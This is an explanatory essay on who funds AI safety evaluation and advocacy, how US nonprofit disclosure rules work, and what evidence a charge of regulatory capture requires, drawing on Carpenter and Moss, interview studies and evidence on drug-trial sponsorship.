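# How frontier AI companies fund AI safety evaluation and advocacy, and how that funding differs from regulatory capture

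## Who pays for AI safety evaluation and advocacy

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. AI safety advocacy seeks laws, standards or company policies that would limit the harm those models can do. The companies that build the models pay for part of both, and so do people and foundations that own shares in those companies. Some critics call this regulatory capture, which roughly means that an industry has shaped the rules it must follow to its own benefit. Judging that charge requires knowing who paid whom, by what route and for what. Most of the publicly traceable money comes from a few philanthropies, though a foundation with a large stake in OpenAI began to join them in 2026.

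### The organisations

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models and also use third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. These evaluators include METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and SecureBio. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

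An evaluation usually consists of a set of questions or scenarios and an analysis of what the model does with them. For example, to find out whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's network, an evaluator might build a mock network with known weaknesses, tell the model to reach a particular file on it, and count how often the model succeeds over many runs. If the count is high, the developer may train the model to refuse such requests from the public. Other evaluations look for conduct that nobody asked for, such as lying, and some examine the company's safety procedures. Anyone paying for an evaluation also faces a limit on its results, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR are hard to make informative outside the specific setting of the test.

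Grant-makers pay for much of the work on AI safety evaluation and advocacy. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises gifts from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

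Policy centres study AI and advise lawmakers. A large one is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Campaign groups press for particular laws. Fathom, for example, campaigns for bills that would set up independent bodies to check AI companies' work. Governments have their own testing institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

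These categories overlap. The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers act together, launched a grant fund in October 2023. Its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists two foundations and two wealthy individuals as donors alongside the companies.

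### Routes from a developer to a recipient

A funding tie is any transfer of money or valuable goods. One organisation can have several. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists philanthropic donors on its *Funders* page, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its clients and collaborators. Other ties are expected but don't exist yet. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a likely main channel for the wealth that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would release.

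| Route | What passes | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | Payment for specified work | OpenAI to Epoch AI, for developing the FrontierMath benchmark, 2024/25 | Epoch AI |
| Direct grant | Money for the recipient's own project | Google DeepMind, in a 2026 call for research on multi-agent safety with four co-funders | Manifund |
| Pooled fund | Money from several donors, which an administrator grants onward | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
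| In-kind support | Free model use, computing credits, office space or privileged access | AI companies to METR, which does not pay for all the computing it uses | NPR |
| Gifts by employees | Personal wealth, often company shares | Anthropic's executives to Coefficient Giving, expected after the company lists its shares | Semafor |
| Gifts by an investor's foundation | Grants from a body that holds a developer's shares | The OpenAI Foundation's grants for "AI resilience", 2026 | Manifund |
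| Political donation | Money for campaigns or lobbying | Anthropic to Public First Action, an advocacy group, 2026 | Anthropic's own announcement |

Outsiders can see more about some kinds of funding than others. Epoch AI lists a date and dollar amount for nearly every donor, but for clients it lists the year and subject of the work without the price. In-kind support, such as free computing, is even harder to value because the recipient may never learn what it would have cost. Recipients can also have a financial stake in the industry. Epoch AI keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio.

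### What US law makes each recipient reveal

Many organisations in this field are American nonprofits, and the paragraph of the tax code each operates under determines what it must disclose about its donors.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research body, is a 501(c)(3), or charity. Donors can deduct their gifts to a charity from taxable income, and in return the charity may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. Each year a charity files Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and attaches a list of contributors called Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require the list to name everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year. For a charity with broad public support, the threshold is the greater of $5,000 or 2% of its total contributions, so one with $20 million in contributions could leave out a donor who gave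 $390,000.

A charity must release the contribution amounts on Schedule B, but it may black out the contributors' names. The contributor lists of private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company, are public. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, contributors whom an organisation names in its original application for tax exemption are public too.

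Another gap in Schedule B matters more for evaluators. The IRS does not count fees for services as contributions, so a developer that pays an evaluator under contract need not appear on the evaluator's Schedule B, even in the copy that only the IRS sees.

A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, the usual form for an advocacy group that wants to lobby freely. A 501(c)(6) is a trade association that serves its member companies. Since May 2020, neither has had to give the IRS the names of its substantial contributors, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). Both must report the amount of each substantial contribution and keep the names on file in case of an IRS examination. If either type of group spends more than $250 in a year on advertisements for or against a candidate, it must report the spending to the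 Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to the FEC's guidance on independent expenditures.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, provided it gives nothing directly to candidates or parties. It must report its donors to the FEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. On paper, that makes it the most transparent of the four forms. But the Congressional Research Service also notes that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a company gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC can report only the 501(c)(4) as its donor.

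The public learns who funds charities and advocacy groups mostly through voluntary disclosure, so the absence of a company's name from a group's public tax return is not evidence that the company paid nothing.

### Why companies pay, and why some recipients refuse

AI companies say they pay outside evaluators to find things their own staff miss. These evaluators bring specialised knowledge and new ways to probe a model. When the Frontier Model Forum launched its fund, it argued that AI capabilities had moved faster than academic safety research, and that paying for outside work would help its members keep a promise they had made at the White House to let third parties look for flaws. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies made a similar promise by signing a voluntary White House document that commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Companies very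 likely also have a less public motive, since a model that outsiders have tested is easier to defend to customers and lawmakers.

Recipients take company money partly because it brings them into contact with AI developers. An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Epoch AI says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, because their feedback shows which questions matter. It asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that a charity does not subsidise a technology company. Any profit goes into its public research. Recipients can also combine money from several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports commitments of over $30 million during 2025 from funders including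 Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and the companies' AI Safety Fund.

Other organisations decline corporate money. The AI Now Institute has accepted no corporate donations since mid-2022, when it began to operate as an independent organisation. It refuses them because it studies the technology industry and wants to hold it to account. Foundations now fund it, generally without tying the money to specific projects, and it says they do not shape its findings. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim or Epoch AI's similar claim of editorial independence. AI Now's claim that it takes no corporate donations is easier to check, because a single donation would disprove it.

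Refusals of funding also vary in scope. METR turns down payment from AI companies and their employees but accepts free computing. The Astralis Foundation, a UK grant-maker, takes nothing from major AI companies, their staff, governments or political parties active in AI policy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues more generally for philanthropic funding. He told Semafor that governments move slowly and said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

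### How much money there is

No official body tracks funding for the field. Manifund has compiled the most useful public estimate, mainly from funders' own grant databases and statements, as of 1 November 2026. The totals below are sums of its rows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
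| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Smaller funders | 7 | 78 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient alone accounts for 72% of the 2025 total, and the four largest funders together account for 94%. The Coefficient figure may be somewhat high, because $85 million of it comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using that number lowers the total to about $508 million and Coefficient's share to 69%, so its share is about seven dollars in ten either way. Individual recipients can depend on Coefficient even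 more. Epoch AI itemises roughly $50 million in donations received since 2022, about 96% of which came from Coefficient.

Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna fund some of Coefficient Giving's grants. The organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from these donors that year, across all its causes.

The 2026 column is a forecast, so it is less reliable. Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million in grants for the year by mid-October, but the organisation reports committing $352 million in August alone. The database omitted its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. If it spends $250 million, a body whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value will have become the field's second-largest funder within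 a year. Larger donations from employees could follow. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate of $370 billion for the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. That sum covers all causes and depends on planned stock-market listings.

The table lists some grants twice because one funder gives through another, though Manifund thinks the effect is small. The omissions are larger. The estimate leaves out what developers spend on their own safety teams, what they pay evaluators under contract and most of what they give in kind. It also excludes Nvidia's pledge of computing worth $250 million over five years to UK safety and security research, and the companies' AI Safety Fund, although that fund's initial $10 million or so would add less than 2% to the 2025 figure.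 Nor does it count government institutes' budgets, political donations or money for work on AI's social effects, such as the $500 million over five years that ten foundations promised in October 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025).

The estimate relies on guesses for private donors who do not disclose their giving, and Manifund acknowledges that its companion database, Trace, has the same limitation. The estimate also does not separate evaluation and advocacy from basic research, training programmes and the rest of the field, so it cannot show what share of evaluation, or of advocacy, the industry pays for. Calculating those shares would require contract prices and computing costs, which developers and evaluators mostly keep private.

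## What regulatory capture means and what it takes to show it

A claim of regulatory capture is about public rules, so even a complete list of contract prices and computing credits would not show whether AI companies have captured their regulators. A payment to an evaluator or a campaign group is at most an early step toward capture, and scholars disagree about how many of the steps a critic has to prove.

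### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

The suspicion that regulators come to serve the industries they oversee is older than the theory of regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that oversaw the railroads to satisfy the public's demand for supervision and, as it aged, to adopt the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen, though later writers cited it as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission.

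In 1971, the economist George Stigler proposed a general theory that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. His examples included state licences for occupations, which can keep newcomers out of a trade, and state limits on the weight of trucks. On this view, the firms that get regulation are those that want it most and have the most resources to obtain it.

Stigler also proposed deducing a policy's real purpose from who gains and who loses by it. But almost every rule benefits somebody, and another economist, Roger Noll, warned in 1989 that a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed. W. Kip Viscusi's 1992 account of US limits on cotton dust in workplaces shows the risk. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and Viscusi presumed that they now valued the cost the limits imposed on newcomers. But the firms may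 have stopped because American rules are hard to change, or because the public supported the limits.

Carpenter and Moss think scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily on this kind of evidence, so they offer a narrower definition. They define regulatory capture as a result or process in which an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition covers both the text of a law and how officials apply it, but a single favour to a company would not meet it.

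Other definitions are much broader. A legal article, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who in 2006 called capture "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms." By that definition, nearly all successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying by safety groups. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about an AI company's lobbying and still disagree about whether it is capture.

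### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Regulatory capture can be weak or strong. Suppose a rule on testing AI models would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year if officials wrote it with only the public in mind. If industry pressure reduces that benefit to $60 million, the capture is weak, because the public still gains from having the rule. If industry pressure turns the benefit into a net loss of $10 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one.

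The distinction between weak and strong capture depends on harm to the public, whatever the regulator's motives. An agency could write a rule wholly to please an industry and still leave people better off than no rule would. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, calling an agency "captured" tells readers very little unless the critic also says how badly.

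Capture can also lead to either more regulation or less. Stigler worried about companies that want more regulation because it keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for when companies instead weaken rules or their enforcement to save money. They are suspicious, for example, of decisions by two US bank regulators in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally chartered lenders.

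Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most commentators on AI use "capture" in Stigler's sense, in which an established company supports strict rules, such as licensing, to block new entrants. A developer that funds a campaign for testing laws could be accused of this kind of capture, while one that funds a campaign against the same laws could be accused of corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation. Critics should specify whether the money supposedly made the rule stricter or weaker, since evidence for one charge may count against the other.

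### What a claim of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss ask for three things from anyone who claims that capture has occurred:

- an account of the public interest that others can contest and could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

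They leave open how to measure the public interest. It could be what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, or what a cost-benefit analysis recommends. On the economics site ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works well when an agency drifts from a clear mandate, but it helps less where lawmakers have passed few statutes, as with frontier AI at the US federal level.

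AI policy experts do not agree on the goals either. Wei and colleagues asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and received 14 distinct answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but interviewees also mentioned innovation, privacy, competitiveness and legal certainty. These goals can conflict. For example, a rule that delays every new model by three months for testing may prevent harm but slow innovation, so someone who calls a one-month delay "capture" has to explain why the extra two months would have been worth the slower innovation.

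To show a shift, a critic needs something to compare the policy with, such as an earlier draft, the original statute or past enforcement. A match between a rule and an industry's wishes is not enough because, as Carpenter points out in his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), the public may want the same thing. For example, developers and the public may both want an agency to publish clear test instructions, and an agency that publishes them serves both.

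Intent and action are usually the hardest to document. Many accusers point to motive instead, but nearly every regulated company has one. Better evidence sometimes exists. Two of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This is good evidence of Mistral's intent and action. Showing capture would still require evidence that the final law changed in Mistral's favor and that the public was worse off as a result.

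### Cultural capture

Companies can also influence officials without offering them anything. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators come to think like the people they regulate and struggle to imagine another approach. The regulators may not notice this happening.

Wei and colleagues draw on Kwak to describe three ways this can work. Officials may see themselves as part of the same group as people in the industry, know them socially, or defer to their status. Status seems the most relevant to AI. One expert said elected officials echo technology executives partly to be close to "the cool tech CEO." Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, which leaves the companies' own engineers as the only people whose opinion counts. No interviewee thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in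 the way Kwak describes in finance.

Carpenter and Moss accept that cultural capture may be increasingly important, but they hold it to the same standard as other kinds of capture. The companies must have deliberately tried to change how officials think, for their own benefit, and the public must have lost as a result. A dinner invitation would not establish this, but a company's written plan to use dinners to turn officials against a testing rule would come much closer if the rule then failed and the public was worse off without it.

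### What AI policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues conducted one of the few studies that look for capture in AI policy specifically. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry produced by influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms. Persuading officials to adopt a good policy is therefore not capture, nor is a bad policy that industry had no part in. Because the definition does not list intent as a separate condition, it is somewhat easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's.

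The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grant-makers, mostly in the United States. They contacted nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

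| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Using money or computing to shape what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestige or technical skill | 7 |
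| Media capture | Paying for sponsored content, co-hosting events and befriending journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving campaign money or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Other channels, including staff moving between government and industry and the capture of private auditors, came up in six or fewer interviews. The counts reflect what a small, non-random group of experts thought important in early 2024, after seeing a prepared list. They do not measure how often companies use a channel or how well it works.

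Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and the experts disagreed about how likely that was. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force rivals to catch up. An economist replied, in effect, that legal barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. That argument is strong for the few companies at the frontier but weaker for smaller developers, who could face the same paperwork with far less money if a law covers them.

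### A count of capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. Seven researchers discussed news reports weekly for more than ten months and combined what they learned with earlier work on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, pressure on other companies, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

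The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that its own members had shared in a private forum, and used them to test the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article, marked every mechanism they saw, copied out the supporting passage and then discussed each disagreement. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles.

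The labels required a lot of judgement. Before discussing the articles, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of them and had none in common for 35. For example, only one reader labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government. They dropped that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. The readers eventually agreed on an answer for each article, but another pair might well have settled on different ones.

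The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The team had picked the forum articles because they concerned regulation and capture, so they were bound to contain more examples.

Even if readers agreed perfectly, the method could not distinguish influence from capture, because a reader could mark a mechanism without any evidence that a policy had changed or that the public had lost anything. The list of mechanisms includes paying for outside research, so an AI company's grant to a university lab would count regardless of what the lab published. The list also includes ignoring an existing law, so breaking a privacy law would count even if the regulator did its job and fined the company.

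Birhane and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that they do not try to measure how far capture occurs, and that their results do not establish any effect on regulatory outcomes. Their public summary is less cautious. It defines corporate capture as a process by which public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people, and reports "249 cases fitting capture patterns," which a reader could easily take to mean 249 cases of capture. The list is more useful as a set of things to investigate.

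### From a payment to a captured rule

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test whether its models can help people break into computer networks. A government agency then writes a rule that requires outside testing for some models before release but exempts the developer's cheaper ones. A critic who learns of the payment may conclude that the developer has captured the agency. That conclusion follows only if six claims are true.

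| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a funding record can show |
|---|---|---|
| The company paid the evaluator | A contract, a grant listing or a statement from either side | All of it, if the record is complete |
| The payment gave the evaluator an incentive to please the company | The share of income at stake, the renewal terms and who could end the deal | Part of it: the amount, the dates and sometimes the terms |
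| The incentive changed the findings | Altered drafts, dropped tests, or a different result from an unpaid evaluator with the same access | Nothing |
| The findings shaped the rule | Agency documents that rely on the findings, and changes to the text that follow from them | Nothing |
| The rule moved away from the public interest and toward the industry | Successive drafts, judged against a stated account of the public interest | Nothing |
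| The company sought that result | Lobbying records, formal comments, messages or plans | Very little, unless the record states a purpose |

The incentive a payment creates depends partly on its size relative to the evaluator's budget. A $50,000 contract matters little to an evaluator with a budget of $10 million, but a great deal to one with a budget of $100,000. Evaluators also have a reason to resist pressure from clients, because if they became known for flattering them, their reports would be worthless to everyone else.

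It is harder to show that the incentive changed a particular finding. Researchers in other fields have measured differences between industry-funded studies and other studies. An average difference across many studies can justify suspicion of a new one, but it can't show that a particular evaluator softened a particular report. In the example, the best evidence would be a draft in which the evaluator called the cheaper models dangerous and a final version, revised after the company's comments, in which it did not.

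Findings then have to reach the people who write rules and influence what they write. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied part of this route by examining 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. It found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources.

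This is useful evidence about one public channel. It does not cover private meetings, which the experts in the 2024 interviews considered important, and a count of citations does not show which cited claims officials believed. Tran and colleagues also describe conflicting research on whether comments matter. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the time when an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. So even if the agency in the example cited the evaluator's report, the critic would still need to find the sentence of the rule that changed because of it.

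The direction of the change matters too. If the evaluator had found the cheaper models dangerous and the agency had tightened its rule in response, the company's money would have contributed to stricter regulation.

Each claim may seem likely by itself, which makes the whole argument seem stronger than it is. If a critic is certain of the payment and gives each of the other five claims a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 17%.

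Companies can also capture a regulator without paying any evaluator. The developer in the example might have won its exemption by lobbying the agency directly, while the evaluator did honest work that nobody at the agency read. A critic who focuses on the evaluator's funding could miss the lobbying.

### Two objections to the strict standard

One objection is that an industry can skew policy in its favor without anyone planning it. AI companies control much of the computing power needed to study large models, so academics who depend on it may come to choose questions that suit those companies. Officials consult company engineers because the government has few of its own. A company can also support researchers who already agree with it, without changing anyone's opinion, as a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues. The public may lose as much from this structural influence as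 from a deliberate campaign.

Carpenter and Moss require intent because rules can benefit an industry for innocent reasons, such as coincidence, a mistake by officials or a side effect of serving the public. The right remedy also depends on the cause. If policy leans toward AI companies because only they understand the technology, limits on lobbying would do little, but governments can hire engineers and pay for public computing, as Wei and colleagues recommend. It is clearer to call this kind of influence structural and show the harm it does than to broaden the meaning of "capture" to include it. Even without the intent requirement, evidence of funding would not be enough to show capture, because a critic would still have to show that industry influence produced a policy that harmed the public.

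Carpenter and Moss state the intent requirement in two ways. The stricter version says companies must knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, while the looser one says only that they must intend the policy shift. An executive who seeks light rules because he sincerely believes they are best for everyone would meet only the looser version. That version is more practical, because it is much easier to document what a company asked for than what its executives believed.

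The other objection is that such a strict standard will let real capture go unproved, because much of the evidence is in private messages and company files. The American case that Carpenter and Moss consider closest to full proof concerns the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate committee that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Carpenter and Moss still think nobody has fully proved the airlines' role, so it is unclear whether any case could meet the standard.

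They concede that they may miss some capture, and accept this because they believe false diagnoses are far more common. False diagnoses also do damage, because people who diagnose capture often demand that the government abolish the regulation. Companies can use the accusation against rules they dislike, so Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations.

The standard also applies only to what a critic can claim to have proved. Without proving capture first, journalists can investigate a suspicious payment, and legislatures can require disclosure or stop officials from owning shares in the companies they oversee. But the objection is right that when most of the records are private, a lack of proof is weak evidence that no capture has occurred.

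### Why a biased evaluator is not a captured regulator

Many organisations that receive money or computing from AI companies have no regulatory power. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research can publish an alarming result about a model, but it cannot forbid the model's release, fine the developer or write the rules the developer must follow. In the strict sense, capture means redirecting regulation, either in the law or in how officials apply it, so it cannot happen to an organisation that neither makes nor applies regulation.

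An evaluator might still choose easier tests to keep a client, which would bias its findings. It might also delay an embarrassing report because it depends on the developer for access to the next model. Some experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried about AI auditors' independence and incentives. A policy analyst added that auditors and company staff attend many of the same events, which could give them a shared outlook.

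Wei and colleagues discuss these problems as "private regulator capture", which covers private organisations that do some of a regulator's work, including bodies that write technical standards. They classify it as an indirect route. It leads to capture of public policy only if the evaluator or standards body then influences policymakers and the resulting policy harms the public.

If an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model and the developer releases it, people could get hurt even if no regulator ever read the report. Calling the evaluator "captured" would add little to the accusation. "Biased" and "dependent" are more exact terms, and an outsider can check them by asking who chose the tests and who could have stopped publication.

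This could change if a government required companies to get a private auditor's certificate before selling a model. The auditor would then be applying public regulation, and a company could capture it in the strict sense by repeatedly securing lenient certificates against the public interest. The bills that Fathom campaigns for could bring some evaluators closer to that position.

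## Conflict of interest, the effect of sponsors and the limits of disclosure

An evaluator paid by a developer has a conflict of interest from the day it signs the contract, even if it never softens its findings to please the developer. The usual definition comes from medicine: the political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out in 1993, and the US Institute of Medicine adopted a similar version in 2009. In both versions, a professional has a duty to serve a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the accuracy of research, and a secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as money or a promotion. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence the professional's judgement about the primary one.

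Because the definition concerns circumstances, a conflict can exist without anyone having done anything wrong. When an evaluator is asked about its funding, insisting that it is honest does not show that it has no conflict.

The secondary interest need not be money. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure, includes cases in which two professional duties clash. An unpaid evaluator faces such a clash if it has promised a developer confidentiality and then finds something the public ought to know.

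People often use "conflict of interest" loosely to mean bias, dependence or corruption. An evaluator that tests whether a developer's model can break into computer networks has a conflict of interest if the developer will decide next month whether to renew its contract. Its results are biased if its staff count unclear runs as failed break-ins more often than they would for a developer that wasn't paying them, whether or not they notice. An evaluator that takes no money but needs the developer's permission to test the next model is dependent. Agreeing to drop its most worrying test in exchange for a renewal would be corruption. An outsider can often establish a conflict or a dependence from a contract. Showing bias requires evidence about the results, and showing corruption also requires evidence of what people knew or agreed to.

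Bias is probably far more common than corruption. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) discuss doctors who did business with opioid makers and overprescribed their drugs. Many of those doctors could plausibly have believed that the drugs were right for their patients. On this account, self-interest has the most influence where the correct answer is uncertain, because people can follow it and still think themselves objective. AI evaluation requires many such uncertain judgments, including how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and whether a half-finished attack counts as a success.

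### Sponsors and drug trials

The largest body of evidence on how sponsors affect results comes from medicine. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to compare, so researchers can group them by sponsor and check whether the results differ. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of such comparisons published since the mid-1990s.

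Cochrane, which is known for systematic reviews of medical evidence, has pooled many studies of how industry sponsorship relates to research findings. An early version of its review covered 48 papers on drugs and medical devices. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, industry-sponsored studies in that version were more likely than others to report that a product worked and to recommend it overall, and less likely to find harms. Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017 with 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, and their results were the same as or close to those of earlier reviews. The pattern also appears outside drug research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found that review articles on passive smoking were far more likely to call it harmless if their authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

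The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives a sense of the size of such differences. It includes 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of the 106 (80%) funded by industry and others. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, because the odds of a favourable result were about 12 to 1 (279 to 24) in the first group and about 4 to 1 (85 to 21) in the second. This does not mean that favourable results were nearly three times as likely. Every trial in the comparison had some industry money, so the figures do not measure the gap between industry research and independent research. The sample may also contain unusually many successes, since doctors have more reason to cite trials of treatments that work.

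Researchers call this kind of difference a funding effect, and it can arise in several ways. A company may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, which does not distort the results. It may test its drug against a weak alternative, which makes the comparison unfair even though every number in the report is correct. It may leave disappointing trials unpublished. Or its analysts may choose whichever of several defensible methods gives the most favorable result.

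Even if distortion explained the whole difference, most of the favourable findings would stand. Of every 100 trials that industry alone funded, 92 favoured the sponsor. If the true rate were the 80% found in the other trials, about 12 of those 92 results, or 13%, would be products of distortion, and the funding statement would not show which ones. Knowing who funded a study is a reason to check what the company compared its drug with and whether it published its plan in advance, but it isn't enough on its own to call the study wrong.

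This kind of research would be hard to repeat on AI evaluations. Prices and donations of computing are mostly private, so a researcher could not reliably sort evaluations by how much the developer paid. Evaluators also often write their own tests, so their results may not be comparable. The sponsor's wishes are less obvious too. A drug company almost always wants its product to look both effective and safe. An AI developer may want a high score in mathematics and a low score in planning a cyberattack, though some of the same abilities may raise both scores. A useful study would therefore have to record which result the sponsor wanted, then compare paid and unpaid evaluators who had tested the same model for the same danger with the same access.

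### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Comparisons of finished studies cannot establish what would happen if someone changed who chooses and pays the tester. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested such a change with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. To deter cheating, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit one plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates over a false report. But plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees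 on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

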